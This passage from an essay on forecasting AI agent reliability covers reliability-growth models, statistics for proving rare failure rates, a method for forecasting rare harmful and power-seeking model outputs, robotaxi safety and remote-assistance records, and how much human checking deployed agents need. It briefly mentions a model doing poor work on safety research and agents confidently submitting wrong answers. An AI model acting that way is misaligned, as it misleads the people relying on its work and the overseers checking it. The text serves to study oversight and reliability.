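The crossing point is a very unstable measure. It was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope almost matched the human one. If people had succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the estimated 22%, Opus 4.5's would have been 36 minutes. That higher rate is quite possible, because METR considers its testers poorly motivated to finish long tasks. The essay acknowledges both problems and asks for better human data.

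Human results also help check the formula. With the testers' fitted slope, it gives them a 99% horizon of less than two seconds. Skilled programmers can do many longer tasks with a failure rate below 1%, so either the testers' results or the curve must be misleading for tasks this short. The 20-second figure for Opus 4.6 may be misleading for the same reason.

Whether to judge agents against people depends on the decision. A company choosing between a clerk and an agent should compare their success rates, and it would be unfair to require 99% from only one of them. A hospital deciding whether to let an agent change prescriptions without review also needs to know the agent's absolute failure rate, because its mistakes can harm patients. A person who can't finish a task usually says so, while an agent may confidently submit a wrong answer, and a success rate counts both as the same failure.

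### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Engineers were studying how products become more reliable long before AI agents existed.

James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, reported in 1964 that failure rates for several kinds of machinery fell in a regular way as engineers tested them and fixed the faults they found. On paper with logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. In other words, the failure rate follows a power law:

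failure rate ∝ T^(−α)

T is the total amount of testing so far, and α measures how effective the fixes are, commonly between about 0.3 and 0.5. Cutting the failure rate tenfold requires multiplying total testing by 10^(1/α), which is 100 when α is 0.5 and more than 2,000 when α is 0.3. The amount of testing needed rises so steeply because common faults show up first. A fault that appears once in a million hours is unlikely to turn up in the first thousand, and developers can't fix it until it does.

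Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on computer vision, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. He said Tesla's driving software gained perhaps two or three nines in five years, or roughly one every two years. He meant this as a warning that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the beginning, but his estimate is still much more optimistic than Duane's law, under which each nine takes far more work than the last.

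The horizon formulas also predict that, for tasks of a fixed length, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time. With a constant failure rate, each nine takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months. With a logistic curve and a β of 0.6, it takes about two years. The table below compares the predictions for an agent that now succeeds 90% of the time. The Duane rows assume an α of 0.5 and a year of testing so far.

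| Prediction | Years to 99% | Years to 99.9% | Years to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, horizons doubling every 4.3 months | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Logistic with β = 0.6, same doubling time | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Karpathy, two years per nine | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Duane, same amount of testing every year | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| Duane, total testing doubling every six months | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |

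The last two rows show that Karpathy and Duane can both be right, since Karpathy was talking about work and Duane about testing. If testing grows exponentially, because a company has more customers each year or runs more automated tests, Duane's law also gives a constant time per nine. The million-year figure applies only if a developer never expands its testing.

Duane's law therefore suggests that new nines of reliability could arrive at a steady pace in programming, where automated testing can keep growing for years, but more and more slowly where each test needs a real patient or court case.

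Neither rule was designed for products that change as much as AI models do. Duane's engineers kept the same machine and removed its faults one by one. An AI developer replaces the model every few months, and the new one can have faults that the old one didn't, as GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research showed. Some of the gains from testing may carry over, since developers can run their old tests on each new model. But a forecaster who extrapolates a smooth curve through several models should allow for an occasional model that is less reliable than the one before it.

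### How many clean runs are enough?

Proving that an agent is reliable can take longer than making it reliable. If an agent fails with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n. This chance is 5% when q is approximately 3/n. So after 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs, and each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many.

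A single failure raises the requirement from 3,000 runs to about 4,700. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 60,000. Repeating the same few tasks isn't enough, because an agent may always succeed on those and always fail on others. METR's suite has about 230 tasks. Even a perfect score on it wouldn't establish 99% reliability, because an agent that passed every task on every attempt could still fail 1.3% of similar tasks.

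For very high reliability, the numbers become impossible. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Regulators wanted the most critical software on airliners to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one aircraft. (The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove the safety of self-driving cars by mileage alone.)

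Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a clean record justifies when nothing else is known about the system. If it has run for a certain time without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without a failure. A month without errors therefore justifies moderate confidence about the next month and very little about the next ten years. They also considered other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process, experience with similar products, and running several independently written versions of the software side by side. All of these help, but none can support a figure like one in a billion. Extrapolating reliability growth can't either, because it assumes that the trend will continue far beyond the data.

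Few uses of AI need reliability close to that level. A company that processes invoices might accept one serious error in 10,000, which 30,000 runs without a serious error would establish. Running this many automated tests is affordable if a computer can check the results. But the test invoices would have to resemble the company's own, and the company would have to consider repeating the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

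### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The 3/n rule treats every run as a pass or fail. A test can reveal more if it also measures how close the model came to failing. This is the idea behind *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They wanted to predict failures that a test of a few hundred or a few thousand questions would probably miss, but that would appear once millions of people were using a model.

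The method begins with a sample of questions similar to those users will ask. For each one, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will give a particular harmful response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The response may be far too unlikely to appear in an ordinary test, but a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write, so the researchers can often calculate the chance of a specific harmful text without waiting for the model to produce it.

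Jones and colleagues then look only at the most dangerous questions in the sample. Statisticians who study floods and other extremes have found that the largest values in a sample often grow in a regular way as the sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put the probabilities of a harmful response on a suitable logarithmic scale. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of 10,000 would have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

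To check their forecasts, the researchers hid most of their data and predicted it from the rest. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000 questions about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested the method on misaligned behavior, such as power-seeking choices. Some of their forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of questions.

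A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin. An insurer that expected between one and 100 claims a year would struggle to set a premium. But the 3/n rule is much less precise. After 900 questions without a harmful response, we can conclude only that the average failure rate is probably below one in 300. A service answering a million questions a day could then have anywhere from no failures to more than 3,000 each day.

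The method has limits that matter for agents. It requires a precise definition of the failure in advance, so it can't predict one that nobody has thought of. The sample also has to resemble real use, which is difficult when attackers search for unusual questions. An agent's mistake may result from hundreds of actions, each reasonable on its own, and the probability of a long chain of actions is much harder to estimate than that of a short answer.

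The method also forecasts how one model will behave as more people use it, not how reliable next year's model will be. Time horizon trends do cover future models, but they are too imprecise at 99% reliability. This method can forecast much rarer failures but has to be reapplied to each model. If a developer applied it to every new model with the same questions, forecasters could extrapolate from the resulting record of rare failures. The developer could also publish each forecast on release day and compare it with the failures it found in the first million uses.

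## What does the record of self-driving cars show?

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any AI system that has moved from demonstration to paid service. Google began its project, which became Waymo, in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. Such services arrived years later than executives across the industry had promised. The cars now injure people much less often than human drivers do, but the companies won't disclose how often a person has to help the cars.

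### Six forecasts and their outcomes

Three of the forecasts below come from companies. Google co-founder Sergey Brin made his at the signing of California's self-driving law, Ford made its in a public announcement, and Elon Musk made his to Tesla's investors. The other three come from Rodney Brooks, who published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score it every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth annual update.

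| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo's public driverless service opened in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals will work in ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford never launched one, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee on board |
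| Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxis in a major US city before 2021, even with fixed pick-up points | Phoenix, 2020, with remote human help |
| Brooks, January 2018 | None that pick up and drop off anywhere before 2032 | San Francisco, by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
| Brooks, January 2018 | None in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026 |

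Musk's forecast was the furthest off. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports International Energy Agency figures showing that the world had only about 8,000 commercial robotaxis at the end of 2025. Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen fell due by the end of 2025, and by his scoring none came true. Brooks chose the examples, and executives often announce dates to attract investors or motivate staff, so these were never careful probability estimates. Still, all 18 were too early, whereas honest forecasts with random errors would sometimes have been too late.

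Brooks did better than the companies, though his method makes this easier. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year fails only if the event comes sooner, so it stays correct even if the event never happens. He acknowledges this about his Mars predictions, which he now considers far too optimistic but still expects to mark as "not wrong" when their dates pass.

Brooks's scores also depend on what "driverless" means. He excludes services whose cars get help from remote staff, and by that standard neither Phoenix in 2020 nor San Francisco in 2024 proves him wrong. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he relaxed the standard for the 50-city prediction and declared it correct early, since nobody was likely to go from ten cities to 50 in a year. If he relaxed it for the other two predictions, he would have been wrong about Phoenix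 by a few months and about San Francisco by about eight years. In an online discussion, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a reader accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and argued that a car needing help only a small fraction of the time should count as self-driving. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how often the cars get help.

Forecasters remain optimistic about the next few years. LEAP's median expert predicts that self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). LEAP's question is about adoption, which could stall even if the cars are very safe. Brooks expects the business's success to depend on how often humans intervene,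 because that determines profits.

### Crashes per million miles

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety figures in the industry. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 50.7 million of them since the end of March.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Number of Waymo crashes (approximate) |
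|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |

Waymo had three of the most serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so luck can't explain the difference. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes were rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. The counts include every crash in which a Waymo was hit, whoever was at fault.

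The human figures come from police records for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's advantage on injuries would fall from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison gives 82% without any such adjustment.

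The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. But Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is about 66% lower than even the human rate in Phoenix.

The comparison covers only surface streets, in cities that don't get much snow. It excludes freeways, where Waymo cut back its service in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Hubbard also reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Empty cars may lower Waymo's injury figures, since nobody is inside to get hurt, but they can't explain the airbag result, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

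An independent study supports Waymo's general conclusion but finds a smaller effect. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research group funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. For injury crashes alone, the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The studies differ more on minor damage than on harm to people, so a forecaster should specify which type of crash a question covers.

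Raw counts and rates can move in opposite directions. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell. Someone who correctly forecast the rise in crashes might have concluded that the cars were getting worse.

### Why 275 million miles is not enough

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically reliable result. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive, with the exact formula behind the 3/n rule for clean runs. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than F per mile, the fleet has to drive n miles without a death:

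n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet with the same death rate would average three deaths over about 275 million miles and would have a 5% chance of none. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

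A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to finish. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means driving 8.8 billion miles. That would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before putting them on sale.

Waymo has since driven 275 million miles by carrying passengers. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, it covers that distance in about 16 months, and its total would have passed that mark in July. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of blame.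 With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Driving the 8.8 billion miles would take Waymo more than 40 years at its current pace.

The calculation also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a comment on this point by Lorenzo Strigini, who had studied the same problem for aircraft software. Waymo's total miles come from many versions of its software and a growing list of cities. The company argues, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a firm conclusion. But the combined statistics describe an average of past versions rather than the newest one, which passengers ride in.

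Injuries provide evidence much sooner than deaths do. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving fewer than four million miles without an injury. Waymo now drives about that far every week. Forecasters who want early evidence should therefore ask about injuries, although a car that prevents most minor injuries might not prevent the same share of deaths.

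One bad crash can also end a service long before the statistics are clear. RAND warned in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then the leading American service, dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. Brooks recounts that Cruise was not entirely open about the incident, and that its owner, General Motors, suspended operations that year and closed the service in December 2024. A forecast of Cruise's crash rate would not have predicted the closure.

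### The people who help the cars

Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, though the country has since loosened the rule.

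Waymo's remote agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when its software cannot determine what to do, and an agent looks at the situation and gives advice, which the software can accept or reject. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of the agents work in the Philippines. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special team in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car. Tesla gives its remote staff more control by letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

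The record doesn't show how often remote workers intervene. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies for this figure for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from his office, and all seven refused to give it. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the refusals are a matter of fact. Brooks writes that people believe the cars request help every few miles, but gives no source.

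Waymo's staffing figures at least put an upper limit on how much its remote agents help. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, and in that time Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles and complete more than 400,000 rides. Remote help therefore takes at most one minute and 46 seconds of staff time per ride, and less if agents spend part of their shifts waiting. The cars drive about ten miles per ride, which would take a human driver 24 minutes at 25 miles an hour.

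These figures don't show how often the cars request help. If they did so every five miles, the agents would still have up to 53 seconds for each request, which might be enough for a simple question. The limit also excludes other workers, whose tasks are mostly part of a taxi driver's job. Other staff answer passengers' calls, clean the cars and plug them in, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

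An average also doesn't show when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm. So many asked that a backlog built up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo then changed the software so that cars would ask less often in a power cut. This reduces the work of oversight but also removes a check that the company had added as a precaution.

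Remote help can introduce errors too. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to correct software that had let them pass stopped school buses. According to Senator Markey's report, the National Transportation Safety Board later described a case in which a Waymo illegally passed a bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. If the agent's mistake were counted as human error and the car's decision as correct, the software would look better than the service that passengers and schoolchildren rely on.

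### Two official series and their breaks

California and the federal government have both collected data that looks ideal for forecasting. Each series has problems that a forecaster could easily miss.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement happens when the system detects a failure and gives up control, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. The second condition depends on the driver's judgment, and a cautious driver may take over from a car that would have handled the situation safely. Google's first report, for late 2014 and most of 2015, listed 341 disengagements. The company explained that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered most of these cases routine. Companies also choose where to test, and quiet suburban roads produce fewer disengagements than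 city centers.

Ranking companies by miles per disengagement can give absurd results. According to the reader who criticized Brooks, Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024 and Zoox about 28,000. By that measure, Zoox's cars would be almost three times as reliable. Yet Waymo was already running a large driverless service in San Francisco, and Brooks puts Zoox about two years behind.

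The disengagement reports also stopped covering the most useful miles, those driven in commercial service. Under rules that California introduced in 2018, companies with a permit for such service do not have to report disengagements for those miles. As Waymo moved its proven cars into service, the reports increasingly covered new vehicles and unfamiliar areas. Its published rate could therefore get worse while its service got better. A forecaster who asked in 2017 how many miles Waymo would drive per disengagement in 2024 would have received a figure, but it would have measured something different from what they had asked about.

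In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The agency wanted to find defects and enforce recalls, so it didn't ask for mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that were serious enough for a police report, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

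The order at first covered very minor events, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. The IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened. That left 736 crashes on public roads. The researchers judged only 22% of these serious enough that a person would have called the police. Some of these decisions were close. For example, they assumed that nobody would have reported a crash if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

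In 2025 the regulator raised the threshold for reporting property damage, so companies no longer had to report many small scrapes. Anyone who extrapolated the total number of reports through that year would have mistaken the new rule for better driving. The regulator also removed the zip code from the form in June and restored it in September, which makes it harder to compare crashes with human driving in the same neighborhoods. Companies still had to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so a forecast of airbag crashes per million miles would still have worked, as long as Waymo kept publishing its mileage.

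### What carries over to software agents

Self-driving cars still had trouble with rare situations after hundreds of millions of miles. In November 2025 Brooks stood in front of a Waymo to stop it from squeezing past a delivery truck with a long load hanging off the back. The car tried three times before it turned around, apparently with remote help. AI agents that work on computers will also meet rare situations, and testers can't list them all in advance. For example, an agent that handles invoices might have to deal with a supplier that changes its name halfway through a contract.

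Copies of the same software also tend to fail together, as they did in the power cut. If a company replaces 1,000 clerks with 1,000 copies of one agent, all of them could misread a new tax form on the same morning. The company's human reviewers might be overwhelmed that day, even if they can easily handle the average number of questions. A forecast of oversight burden should therefore cover the busiest hours as well as the average.

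Companies can hide human help at least as easily with software as with cars, since a customer who receives a finished report can't see whether a person corrected it. Without a count of all the work an agent has done, a list of its failures is as hard to interpret as Cruise's 50 crashes. Crashes can be measured against miles driven, but agents' tasks vary widely in length and difficulty, so companies would first have to agree on what to count.

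Other parts of the record apply poorly to AI agents. A car can kill someone in a second, while many office mistakes can be reversed if somebody notices them in time. Robotaxi companies need permits in states such as California and have expanded city by city, but a developer can release an agent to millions of customers in a day. The eight years between Brin's forecast and the Phoenix service are therefore a poor estimate of how long agents will take to enter ordinary use.

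Faster releases make safety evidence harder to collect. Waymo checks each new version of its software against set criteria before release, and its cars have done the same basic task for years, so miles driven on earlier versions still provide some evidence about its current cars. An AI developer may replace a model after a few months and let customers give the new one longer and riskier work. By the time an agent has completed enough tasks to show that serious failures are rare, most customers may have moved on to its successor.

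## How much human checking does deployed AI need?

Robotaxi companies won't disclose how often people help their cars, but developers of AI agents have begun to publish comparable figures. Most of these figures come from programming, where a person can watch an agent work and a computer can test much of the result. People are giving agents longer tasks and approving more of their actions without reviewing them. Employers would most want a forecast of how many minutes of checking each usable piece of work takes, but there is still no good public data tracking this over time.

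### Measuring the burden

A company that keeps ordinary work logs could calculate four measures of oversight burden.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per run | Times a person corrects, redirects or rescues the agent, divided by runs | Longer runs leave more room for interventions |
| Share of actions approved without review | Actions that go ahead without a person looking, divided by all actions | An unreviewed payment counts the same as an unreviewed file search |
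| Review minutes per accepted output | All checking time, including time spent on rejected work, divided by accepted outputs | It falls when reviewers become careless |
| Share of outputs redone | Outputs that a person rewrites or replaces, divided by all outputs | Small repairs may go unrecorded |

Review minutes per accepted output is the measure closest to what an employer pays for. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 100 reports and accepts 80, the figure is 12.5 minutes, because it includes the time spent on the 20 rejected reports. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) similarly argues for measuring accepted work, human attention and the backlog of work awaiting verification. Agents produce code so easily that the number of lines or commits (saved changes) is a poor measure of its value.

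### When delegation saves time

Suppose a person needs H minutes to do a task by hand and R minutes to check an agent's attempt. The agent succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, the person does the whole task. The expected time is:

R + (1 − s)H

This is less than H only when R/H, the checking time as a fraction of the manual time, is less than s, the agent's success rate.

| Time by hand | Time to check | Success rate | Expected time | Time saved |
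|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 80% | 22 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 46% | 52 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 25% | 65 minutes | −5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 95% | 53 minutes | 7 minutes |

The agent in the last row is the most reliable of the four but saves only seven minutes, because checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the task. For tasks like that, a faster way of checking would help far more than a better model. R should also include the time spent writing instructions, which is easy to forget.

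The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker catches only a share c, and each missed failure eventually costs L minutes of work to put right, the expected time becomes:

R + (1 − s)cH + (1 − s)(1 − c)L

In the first row of the table, if the checker catches 90% of failures and each missed failure loses ten hours, the total time rises from 22 minutes to about 33, so delegation still saves time. It stops saving time when a missed failure loses more than about 33 hours. A fair comparison would also count the person's own mistakes. The agent and checker together let through a failure on 2% of tasks, so if the person working alone makes mistakes that lose as much time on 2% of tasks, the time lost is the same either way.

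The formula also shows when checking stops being worthwhile. Without checks, the expected loss is (1 − s)L. With the numbers above, a ten-minute check is worthwhile if the agent fails more than about 2% of the time. If a missed failure results in a loss of 100 hours, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. Oversight burden may therefore stay above ten minutes per task while an agent's failure rate falls from 20% to 3%, then drop sharply when the company decides to check only a sample. A forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier trend would not predict that drop.

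### How companies supervise agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of working agents, found that people supervise them closely. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. The main results cover 86 surveyed systems that were in use or in pilot trials. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. 74% of respondents said that people checked outputs to evaluate their agents, and 52% said they used another AI model as a judge, often alongside people.

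The limits were usually deliberate. At one company interviewed, an agent investigates software outages but can only write reports for engineers, who decide what to change. Some teams have a model score its confidence in each answer, send the low-scoring answers to experts and check a random sample of the rest. This takes much less work than reading everything, but it works only if the model gives its wrong answers low scores, which it often didn't do in the Princeton tests.

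Checking can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the agent. If an agent prepares insurance claims for doctors, the clearest feedback on its work comes when an approval is delayed or money is lost, which may be long after a reviewer has signed off on the claim.

These percentages are rough estimates. Only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation, so even in a random sample the 74% could plausibly be anything from 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, since many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and events. The number of steps is also a poor measure of time, because one approval might take three seconds and another an afternoon. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, and repeating the survey would be valuable mainly for showing the trend.

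### What people do as they gain experience

A developer can measure supervision directly from its product's logs. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action, but the auto-approve setting lets the agent act without approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By users' 750th session, the share was above 40%.

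Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Users who let the agent run have to watch it and step in, which is seldom necessary when they approve every action. The share of actions approved without review can therefore rise without a matching fall in attention, so a forecast of that share or of the interruption rate alone could mislead.

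Anthropic also found that the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in the conclusion, and the mix of users was changing quickly over the same period.

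The evidence is thinner for companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message), 73% appeared to involve a person. The true figure is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People can't practically approve every step of a task that has hundreds, so they may be checking least closely where mistakes are hardest to spot. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still 8,000 in every million.

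### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures better show how quickly the need for human help is falling. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

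Under the break-even formula, a researcher with a three-hour task could have spent up to 41 minutes on instructions and checks in March without losing time, and up to 83 minutes in October. Both figures are probably too low, because the formula counts every task that needed help as a complete failure, even though one sentence from the researcher may be enough to correct the agent.

An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If checking took a third of the manual time for both, using agents would save a lot of time on the monitoring but waste some on the code, so an employer would need a separate forecast for each.

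Some of the improvement may come from people rather than models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and someone who has learned what an agent can't do will stop asking it to. That learning reduces how much oversight is needed, as a better model does, but it doesn't carry over to a new customer. A forecaster could separate the two effects by asking about a fixed set of tasks as well as the tasks people choose to delegate.

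Success rates are much higher when they include tasks completed with help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that success rates rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The excluded tasks may well be the ones that take people longest to check.

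The amount of work agents do also limits how closely people can check it. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. In mid-August, when agents did 3.1 workdays for each human workday, the limit was about 19 minutes. Much of an agent's running time may need no review, such as time spent waiting for an experiment to finish. But the time available to check each hour of agent work roughly halved in two months, whether or not the agents had become twice as dependable.

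Researchers interviewed for the same report complained of "AI slop". Some checking happens after publication. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A measure of review time that stopped at release would have missed that work.

### Timing developers with and without AI

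A randomized trial can measure the net effect of an AI tool, including time spent on prompts, waiting and corrections. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026).

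The programmers could ignore the AI at any time, so they must often have misjudged whether it was helping. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Asking people how much time they spend correcting AI, or how much time it saves them, is evidently a poor way to settle a forecast.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so both results are consistent with no effect. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to social media posts that presented the 18% as an established gain. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup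 of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The true gain was probably larger, because developers avoided the trial when they expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to agree to work without AI. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

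Agents also made working time harder to measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else until it finished, so the time from start to finish no longer matched the time they had spent attending to the task. Measuring oversight burden requires recording minutes of attention, which few companies do.

### Would a maintainer accept the work?

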